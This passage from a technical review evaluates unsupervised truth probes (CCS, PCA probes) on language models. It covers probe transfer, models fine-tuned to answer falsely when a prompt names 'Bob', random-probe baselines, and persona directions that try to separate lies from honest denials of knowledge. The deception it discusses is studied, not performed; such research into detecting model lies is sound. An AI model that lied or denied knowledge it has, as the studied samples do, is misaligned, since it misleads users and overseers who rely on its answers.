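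To explain which transfers succeed, the researchers compared the directions of the probes. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it gives every dimension the same weight. But the activations varied substantially along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions, and a disagreement along the others hardly affects any score. Ying and colleagues therefore used a weighted version. For a probe with direction u from the training dataset and one with direction w from the target, it is

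u·Σw / √[(u·Σu)(w·Σw)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The measure is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

Suppose activations have two independent entries, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear nearly opposed. The weighted version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the first entry accounts for most of the variance in both probes' scores.

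Across pairs of datasets, a straight line fitted to the weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising if the measure is understood as a correlation between two probes' scores. The target's own probe separates the target's true and false items almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate with it must separate them well too. Because the measure needs a probe trained on the target's labels, it can't predict transfer to questions nobody can answer.

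Even so, it shows why a low cosine between two probes is poor evidence that a model has two separate notions of truth. One failed transfer is also weak evidence for this. As with typos and translations, a new supervised probe trained on the target can help to locate the problem, and one trained on both datasets narrows it down further:

| Probe trained on the target | Probe trained on both datasets | Likely reason for the failed transfer |
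|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails on the target | The target's activations do not separate true from false along a line |
| Succeeds | Succeeds on both | The original probe missed a direction that works for both |
| Succeeds | Fails on at least one | No single direction works for both |

In the second case, the original probe may have found a direction specific to its training data. Ying and colleagues showed that such directions exist by removing the directions that several datasets shared and training new probes on what was left. Most of these probes had high accuracy on their own kind of data and were near chance on the rest. Accuracy on the training dataset isn't enough to tell whether a probe has found a shared direction or a specific one. A failed transfer still matters to anyone who planned to use the probe on the target, whatever the reason for it.

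### Misleading prefixes

A researcher can also keep the same questions but change the context so that the model's output becomes less accurate. If the probe only detects what the model is about to output, the probe's accuracy should fall too.

Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly answered questions before each prompt, in which, for example, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that the model would imitate these answers and get the next question wrong even if it internally represented the right answer. They compared CCS with the model's zero-shot answers, adjusted so that each of the two options came up equally often:

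| Model | Zero-shot, no prefix | Zero-shot, prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 83.8% |

The prefix clearly reduced zero-shot accuracy in only one model, UnifiedQA, and there CCS kept its accuracy. This shows that the CCS probe was not simply copying UnifiedQA's output. However, the result depends on which activations the probe uses. The figures in the table come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, almost as large a drop as in zero-shot accuracy.

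The prefix probably did not make the model give answers it represented as false. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. On film reviews, the prefix also made irrelevant words and numbers more probable as the next token. This could be imitation, since several of the absurd answers in the prefix are numbers, but it looks more like confusion about the task than a preference for the wrong sentiment. The model was also still right far more often than wrong, with 70.9 per cent accuracy.

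In another experiment, which separates the probe from the output more cleanly, Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, and read the activation at the end of the review that followed. The model's output scores at that position gave 71.6 per cent accuracy, and CCS gave 93.7 per cent. CCS must have used information that the output did not reveal, but it may have detected only whether the sentiment word fitted the review.

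### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and Belrose built a stronger test by training errors into the models themselves, rather than describing a biased character in the prompt as Farquhar and colleagues had. They called these models "quirky".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" introduces twelve datasets, each with correct labels and a second set produced by a systematic error. In the addition dataset, the second set counts a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, so 21 + 34 = 65 is labeled true and 21 + 34 = 55 is labeled false. Fine-tuning eight language models on each dataset produced 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make the error when it named "Bob".

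In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a user who can check a model only on easy questions, where it answers truthfully, but needs the probe on hard ones, where it may answer falsely. The researchers used the training data to choose the layer and the sign.

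They scored the probes by the share of a performance gap that each recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is an average AUROC of 0.53, which a probe trained to predict Bob's answers gets when scored against the truth on his prompts. The ceiling is 0.87, which a probe trained to predict the right answers gets on Alice's prompts. CCS and PCA probes each recovered 54% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, for an AUROC of about 0.71, and the best supervised method recovered 75%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, CCS and PCA probes each recovered 66%.

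The probes therefore did not just follow the model's output, which was systematically wrong in Bob's prompts. CCS and PCA probes that did well on Alice's easy questions nearly always did well on Bob's hard ones, whereas some supervised probes in the later layers switched to Bob's answers. Mallen and Belrose consider this consistency across the two contexts the most useful property of the unsupervised methods.

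The advantage depended on training only on Alice's questions. Label-free methods are meant to train directly on the questions of interest, so the researchers also trained them on all the questions, with both names, and chose the sign using Alice's labels. CCS then recovered only 0.15 of the gap and the PCA probe 0.36. This is probably because the name, Bob's wrong answers and any combination of the name with the answer word vary only when both names are included, which adds features the probe could fit.

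Varying the wording of the prompts had a similar effect. In Mistral 7B, the share of the gap recovered from Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions was:

| Prompts | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Ten or more templates | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Varied text, same closing question | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Mixing templates barely affected the supervised probe, so the information needed to identify the right answers was still present. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" largely restored the unsupervised probes' performance. A researcher who tests a label-free probe with one tidy template may get a far better result than a user who applies it to ordinary, varied text.

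*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the test on two models of about 3 billion parameters, one of which uses the recurrent Mamba architecture. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, CCS had an average AUROC of 0.71 and 0.70 in the two models, and the PCA probe 0.71 and 0.68. Training on all the questions reduced CCS to 0.54 in both models but hardly changed the PCA probe. On product reviews in the Mamba model, for instance, CCS fell from 0.98 to 0.51 and the PCA probe only from 0.98 to 0.97. The direction was evidently still prominent, but the CCS optimisation found a different one. The study shares an author and most of its code with the original, so it serves more to extend the result to new models than to check it independently.

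Tests on quirky models can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks what Alice would say, because the two have the same labels. Some of the prompts are also ambiguous in the same way as the prompts about Alice's opinion in the distractor experiments. Four of the twelve datasets contain questions of the form "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?", so a probe that tracked the truth of the completed text would follow Bob's errors and be marked wrong.

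Mallen and Belrose also point out that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track truth but agrees with it wherever people can check. No training examples would then distinguish the mechanism's output from the truth, however well the probe transferred. This case is harder than that of their own models, where the name shows which mechanism is at work and the probe can train on examples where the model is truthful.

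### Relevant and irrelevant context

A truth probe should take relevant context into account. After the sentence "Four children are playing in some water", it should rate "The children are wet" as more likely to be true of a picture, but a sentence about something else should not change the rating. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured whether probes respond to context in this way.

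Researchers put a premise before each claim and measured how far it moved the probe's output. They then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated premise, and divided the size of the new movement by the size of the original one. This ratio would be 0 for a probe that responded only to relevant information, and 1 if the replacement moved the output as much as the original premise did.

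Their unsupervised probe was a variant of CCS that looks for a direction along which the two copies of each pair are mirror images. With Llama-2-7B and school science questions, the results at the most accurate layer were:

| Training prompts | Output, supported claims | Output, contradicted claims | Random characters | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
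| With premises | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The unsupervised probe trained without premises barely distinguished supported from contradicted claims, and irrelevant text moved its output at least as much as relevant text. Random variation could explain some of this, because the real effect was so small. But a supervised probe trained without premises also scored 1.04 for random characters, even though its outputs for supported and contradicted claims were far apart, at 0.78 and 0.24. Training with premises helped the unsupervised probe, but irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of the real premise.

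The researchers also changed the prompt to call the premise incorrect. On the science questions, the average output for supported claims fell from 0.86 to 0.54, close to its value with no premise. On descriptions of pictures, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, even though the model had no access to the picture and so had little evidence for the claim once the prompt rejected the description. The probe's output seems to have depended on whether the claim fitted the scene described, regardless of whether the prompt endorsed the description. A transfer matrix can't rule out that a probe is tracking a feature the datasets share, such as this match between answer and context.

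An intervention gives some evidence that the directions affect the model's processing. In Llama-2-13B, the researchers moved a premise's activations towards "false" along a probe's direction and measured the output for the claim that followed. Claims the premise supported became less likely and claims it contradicted became more likely, as expected, by at most about ten percentage points.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

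The same reply can also be honest in one context and a lie in another. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used such replies to test label-free directions derived from role-play instead of contrast pairs. These persona directions run from a model's average activation while it plays honest characters to its average activation while it plays deceptive ones.

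At the middle layer, one of these directions transferred better on average across a benchmark of lies than supervised probes trained on a single dataset, in three of four models. This average doesn't show that the direction detects lying in general. On one dataset, which consists largely of models denying knowledge they have, the direction mostly followed the wording of a denial. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916 on the Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replies.

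The researchers then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials from that model. When every reply had the same wording, the three main persona directions did no better than the range for random directions in Llama and Qwen, and reached only the edge of that range in Gemma. In Mistral, one of the three exceeded the range.

They also built a direction for knowledge. They wrote the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference between the average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. But a text classifier could tell the two sets of training questions apart 95 per cent of the time, so the direction may partly reflect what the questions are about. With a second set of questions,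 matched in pairs, the classifier was still right 86 per cent of the time.

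## Comparison with supervised and random probes

The persona directions in the last experiment looked much less useful once Al Zami and colleagues compared them with random directions. An accuracy of 75 per cent is hard to interpret by itself, because some datasets are easy for almost any probe and others are hard for all of them. Researchers therefore compare an unsupervised probe with a supervised probe, a random probe and the language model's own answers.

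### Three points of comparison

The supervised probe shows how well a linear classifier can do on the same activations when it is trained with labels. Burns and colleagues concatenated the activations of the two copies in each contrast pair, trained a logistic regression on 60 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. They treated its accuracy as a ceiling, but a supervised probe can do worse than an unsupervised one when it has few labels or is tested on an unfamiliar kind of text.

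The two probes should also have the same input. Mallen and Belrose compared seven probing methods, three of which read only the last token of the prompt. The other four (CCS, the PCA probe and two supervised methods) used contrast pairs. Comparing the supervised and unsupervised methods in this second group shows what the labels contribute, because all four use the same activations.

The random probe provides a baseline. The researcher draws a direction at random and, without training it, scores it like any other probe. If the trained probe's score is the better of two signs or the best of thirty layers, the random probe's score should be selected the same way. Otherwise part of the trained probe's lead comes from the selection.

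The third comparison is with the model's zero-shot answers, which it gives without worked examples. Burns and colleagues took whichever of the two answers the model rated more probable. Calibrating the predictions so that both answers came up equally often raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent, helped by the balanced datasets. A probe that beats the zero-shot answers has used information that is not in those answers, though this information need not be truth.

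### The share of the gap recovered

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS scored 71.2 per cent, calibrated zero-shot answers 67.2 and logistic regression 83.7. One way to combine these figures is the share of the gap recovered, which Mallen and Belrose calculated from AUROC for their quirky models. With accuracy as the measure and chance as the floor, the formula is:

gap recovered = (accuracy − 50) / (ceiling − 50)

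CCS recovers 21.2 of the 33.7 points by which the supervised probe beats chance, or about 63 per cent. Calibrated zero-shot answers recover 51 per cent, so most of CCS's gain over chance was also available by asking the model. CCS covers 4.0 of the 16.5 points between the zero-shot answers and the supervised probe, or 24 per cent.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Zero-shot (calibrated) | CCS | Logistic regression | Gap recovered by CCS |
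|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 41% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 42% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 62% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 79% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 81% |

Compared with each model's zero-shot answers, CCS improved accuracy most in T5, whose answers were poor, and reduced it in RoBERTa. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of the average because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. T0's zero-shot answers and logistic regression were both 90.5 per cent accurate, while CCS was 77.6 per cent accurate.

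These shares aren't comparable with those for the quirky models, because the measure, the floor and the ceiling all differ.

### What an untrained direction can score

Chance accuracy is too low a baseline if random directions regularly exceed it. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tested untrained, randomly initialized CCS probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. On some of these datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75 per cent, though trained CCS probes and supervised probes both did better.

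Choosing the better sign explains only a little of that score. The main reason is probably that truth dominates the contrast-pair differences in easy datasets. Suppose truth accounts for a share s of the variance in the differences, and the rest is normally distributed noise that spreads thinly over many dimensions. The expected accuracy of a random direction, with the better sign, is then

½ + arcsin(√s)/π

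| Truth's share of the variance | Average accuracy of random probes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |

With thousands of dimensions, very little noise falls along any single direction, so a probe along the truth direction would be almost perfect in every row. The random probe's score is therefore a rough measure of how salient truth is. An average of 75 per cent suggests that an unsupervised method would almost certainly find truth in the dataset.

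The average alone can mislead, though. If truth supplied half of the variance and a single unrelated distractor the other half, half of all random probes would be perfect and half would be at chance, which also averages 75 per cent. A plot of the individual scores would distinguish the two cases.

Using random probes as the baseline, instead of chance, can change how well a method appears to work. Suppose CCS scores 85 per cent and a supervised probe scores 95. Measured from chance, at 50 per cent, CCS recovers 78 per cent of the gap. If random probes score 75 per cent and the gap is measured from there, CCS recovers only half of it.

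Burns, replying to Roger, agreed that future work should report random probes, but doubted that they do so well with most models and datasets. He also objected to calling CCS's lead modest, since going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25 to 5 per cent. Both descriptions are fair. The lead is large for someone who wants correct answers, but a score of 95 per cent is weaker evidence for the CCS objective when an untrained direction already scores 75.

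Later studies adopted the random baseline, including the 2026 stress tests by Canavan and colleagues. It would help in reading other results too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with a newer label-free algorithm, ICM, and reports CCS accuracy at the best layer and with the better sign:

| Benchmark | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
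| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% |

On a test set of 400 items, random guessing would average about 56 per cent after choosing the best of thirty independent layers and the better sign. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the actual chance figure is lower, but 53 per cent on Alpaca is still not clear evidence that CCS found anything. The TruthfulQA figure is also below the 68.9 per cent that six surface features reached in the version Namjoo and colleagues audited.

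### Reading the supervised and unsupervised scores together

| Supervised probe | Unsupervised probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The activations contain truth in a linear form, but something else is more salient |
| Low | Low | A linear probe can't read truth at this layer and token |
| High | High | Both may track truth, or both may track a feature that predicts the labels |
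| High, but low on controlled data | High, but low on controlled data | Both follow a shared confound |

The distractor experiments of Farquhar and colleagues fit the first row. Where inserting "Banana" and "Shed" reduced the unsupervised probes to chance, logistic regression on the same activations still worked well, as it did in all their experiments. It could ignore the inserted word because the word did not help predict the labels.

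Roger found the same pattern with a more ordinary change, adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer. On GPT-J's last layer, CCS did much worse than before, while logistic regression was unaffected. The added text hurt CCS less eight layers earlier. Roger's tentative explanation is that the last layer mainly holds information for predicting the next token, which may not include the truth of an earlier sentence. But he could not explain why logistic regression still worked on that layer, which means truth must still have been readable there.

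When the supervised and unsupervised probes both score low, the model may not encode the answers, or the probes may be reading the wrong layer or token. A nonlinear probe might also succeed where a linear one fails. In each case, a better unsupervised objective for a linear probe would not help, so the supervised probe is worth running first.

If the supervised and unsupervised probes both score high, that does little to rule out a confound, because a supervised probe learns whatever predicts the labels, even if that is a surface feature. Most of the classifiers that Namjoo and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA evidently learned such features, and an unsupervised probe that agreed with one of them would have the same fault.

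### What labels can teach a probe

Even on data without surface clues, a supervised probe may learn what people believe rather than what is true. Suppose the labellers are systematically wrong about 10 per cent of the questions. A probe that reproduces their beliefs scores 100 per cent against their labels, while one that tracks truth perfectly scores 90 per cent and, by the formula above, recovers only 80 per cent of the gap. A probe that falls short of the ceiling may therefore be tracking truth more closely than one that reaches it.

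Farquhar and colleagues add that the labels should really record what the model knows, and that no established procedure exists for finding this out.

A supervised probe also learns the task's conventions from the labels. In a dataset of film reviews, for example, the labels show whether a review that praises the acting but condemns the plot counts as positive. An unsupervised probe has to get such conventions from the prompt, so part of the gap between CCS and logistic regression may come from these conventions rather than from knowledge that CCS failed to find.

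### Contrast pairs or the consistency loss

The researcher Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that CCS does little better than a simpler method without a consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues cite his calculation, from the results of Burns and colleagues, that clustering the contrast-pair differences is about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. The gap should be larger if CCS succeeds because truth is logically consistent. Emmons concluded that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss.

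In the current tables of Burns and colleagues, the PCA probe scores 70.1 per cent and CCS 71.2, a ratio of 98.5 per cent. Another variant, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate groups, scores 70.2. Ratios of raw accuracy overstate how similar the methods are, since even random guessing would reach 70 per cent of CCS's accuracy. Measured from the 50 per cent expected by chance, the PCA probe gains 20.1 points and CCS 21.2, a ratio of 95 per cent, which still supports Emmons.

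The results are less similar within single models. The PCA probe beats CCS by 3.6 points in RoBERTa but trails it by 3.3 in UnifiedQA. It trails by 12.3 in T0, which is not included in the averages. The choice of objective can therefore matter, though neither method is consistently better.

Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring consistency entirely, but this is not quite right. Let u and v again be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" copies along a direction, after normalisation. The PCA probe looks for the direction that maximises

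Σ(u − v)² = Σu² + Σv² − 2Σuv

The first two sums are large when the copies lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last part is large when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. A pair at 3 and −3 adds 36 to the total, while a pair at 3 and 3 adds nothing. Taking the difference between the copies therefore already favors directions that put them on opposite sides of zero.

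This supports Emmons's view about where the accuracy comes from, but also means that the PCA probe shares CCS's bias towards salient features. Random probes benefit from the pairs too, because the content shared by the two copies cancels before the random direction is applied, leaving less variation unrelated to truth. A test of CCS's own contribution should therefore use the same pairs for CCS, the PCA probe and the random probe.

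### How often two methods agree

Two probes with the same accuracy may be right about different questions. To find out, a researcher can count how often they give the same answer. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, they agree at the rate

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two probes that are each 80 per cent accurate and err independently agree on 68 per cent of the questions. Both are right on 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). At that accuracy, agreement can range from 60 per cent, if the probes never err on the same question, to 100 per cent, if they err on exactly the same questions.

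The agreement rate also shows how many errors two probes share. If the probes are each 80 per cent accurate and agree on 92 per cent of the questions, they disagree on 8 per cent, so each is wrong alone on 4 per cent. Since each is wrong on 20 per cent, both are wrong on 16 per cent. They therefore share four-fifths of their errors, compared with one-fifth if the errors were independent.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this comparison for CCS and PCA probes, averaging over ten CCS seeds. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods would. They take this as further support for Emmons, and they think it makes their results more relevant to future methods because two methods with different motivations behave alike. The algebra above weakens that second inference, because the methods have more in common than their motivations suggest.

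Agreement above the rate expected from independent probes doesn't show what the two probes have in common. Two probes that both tracked truth would also share errors, because some questions are hard for the model and it has some facts wrong. Agreement is more informative when both probes' accuracy is at chance. In an idealised "Banana" experiment, each probe would classify half of the reviews correctly, so independent probes would agree on 50 per cent. If both tracked the final word, they would agree on every review, or on none if the researcher had happened to give them opposite signs. Either result would show that they track the same feature and that it isn't sentiment.

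### Twenty accurate probes

Cosine similarity compares the probes' directions instead of their answers. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.03 in UnifiedQA (1,024 dimensions) and 0.016 in GPT-J (4,096). Roger ran CCS ten times on each of several datasets and considers the similarities between runs fairly large, noting that even 0.4 would be a lot in so many dimensions. On datasets where CCS is accurate, it therefore seems to end in roughly the same region each time.

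Good probes also exist outside that region. Using a procedure based on an idea of Nora Belrose's, Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second one whose direction was constrained to be perpendicular to the first. He continued for twenty rounds, with each new probe perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all the datasets together, accuracy declined only slightly. In UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered accuracy from 92 to 91 per cent.

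Roger concluded that there are at least twenty truth-like directions, and that identifying the model's beliefs would take much more than the few extra bits of information Burns had hoped for. Mixtures of these twenty are often truth-like too. If each direction can be included or left out, choosing one mixture takes twenty bits.

Burns replied that the twenty probes might all sort statements the same way, because many different boundaries can divide two well-separated groups of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. He cares about how many functionally different classifiers there are, which can't be determined just by finding perpendicular directions.

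A commenter in the same discussion described one way this can happen. If every entry of the activation equals a shared quantity plus a little independent noise, probes that each read a different single entry are perpendicular but give almost the same scores.

A high cosine can mislead too. If two independent entries have variances of 1 and 10,000, probes with directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores have a correlation of −0.98, because the second entry dominates both scores and its weights have opposite signs. Rescaling the entries beforehand, as CCS implementations commonly do, removes this particular discrepancy. Cosine is still useful for checking whether training found a similar direction from different starting points, but it can't replace counting how often two probes agree. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* relied on cosine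 and proposed measuring agreement on test pairs as future work.

Roger also tried removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50 per cent. Burns found this encouraging because it suggested to him that there is functionally only one truth-like feature. But another commenter built artificial data with two separate features that each predicted the label, and linear classifiers failed there too after the difference in means was removed. Once the two groups have the same average, a linear classifier has little left to use, however many features there were. The result therefore doesn't show how many truth-like features the model has.

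Agreement among the twenty probes would be better evidence of whether they are versions of one classifier. If each is 90 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, any two should agree on 82 per cent of the questions, and a majority vote would almost never be wrong. If they are versions of one classifier, they should agree on nearly everything, and a majority vote should be no more accurate than a single probe. Roger expected little gain from combining them.

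He found another problem with calling the directions truth-like. On held-out questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher CCS loss than a probe that outputs 0.4 for every statement. That constant probe has a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.20, the lowest that any constant output can reach. The trained probes often rated both copies true or both false with great confidence, but still answered correctly because they rated the correct copy slightly more likely to be true. A probe can therefore be accurate without having learned the consistency that CCS trains it to have.

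### An alternative to supervised probes or a check on them

Unsupervised probes would be most valuable where nobody can label the answers. Whether they should replace supervised probes there is a matter of dispute.

In an online discussion of CCS, another alignment researcher told Burns that unsupervised methods are mostly helpful for validation. He argued that they work when the model represents truth simply enough, but that a supervised probe with a complexity penalty should also work under nearly the same condition. Adding any available labels could then only improve the chances of success. If a method performs well only with the labels, there is reason to suspect that it has overfitted to them. He was unsure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels, or the reverse.

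Burns largely agreed about validation, but he had the broader aim of specifying enough properties of truth that only truth satisfies them all, and he doubted that human oversight would contribute much to this. He also saw little use in the reverse procedure, because he would not learn much from finding that a supervised probe is consistent in ways people can check.

Later evidence counts against both positions. Farquhar and colleagues showed that consistency under negation is far from enough to single out truth, and they expect a character's beliefs to satisfy many other constraints too. Adding labels has not reliably solved the problem either. Canavan and colleagues found no method that consistently performed well on their stress tests, even among methods that combined unsupervised training with easy labels. Farquhar and colleagues leave open whether it is harder to identify truth without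 labels or to obtain accurate labels for systems that surpass people.

The distinction between supervised and unsupervised probes is also not clear-cut, because a method can need labels at one stage but not another. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) distinguishes three stages at which labels can enter: writing the pairs, finding the direction, and choosing the sign and scoring. Its method takes the difference d between the activations of a true and a false statement and finds the direction v with the largest sum of (v·d)² over all pairs. Exchanging the two statements turns d into −d and leaves the square unchanged, so finding the direction needs no labels. But someone had to know which statement was true to write the pair. Pairs made of one correct and one incorrect answer also require this knowledge, but CCS pairs that answer a question with "Yes" and "No" do not.

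Researchers can check one probe against the other even on questions without known answers. When two probes disagree on a yes-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10 per cent of the questions, their error rates total at least 10 per cent, so at least one probe is wrong on at least 5 per cent. Agreement sets no upper limit on the errors, since both probes could be wrong wherever they agree.
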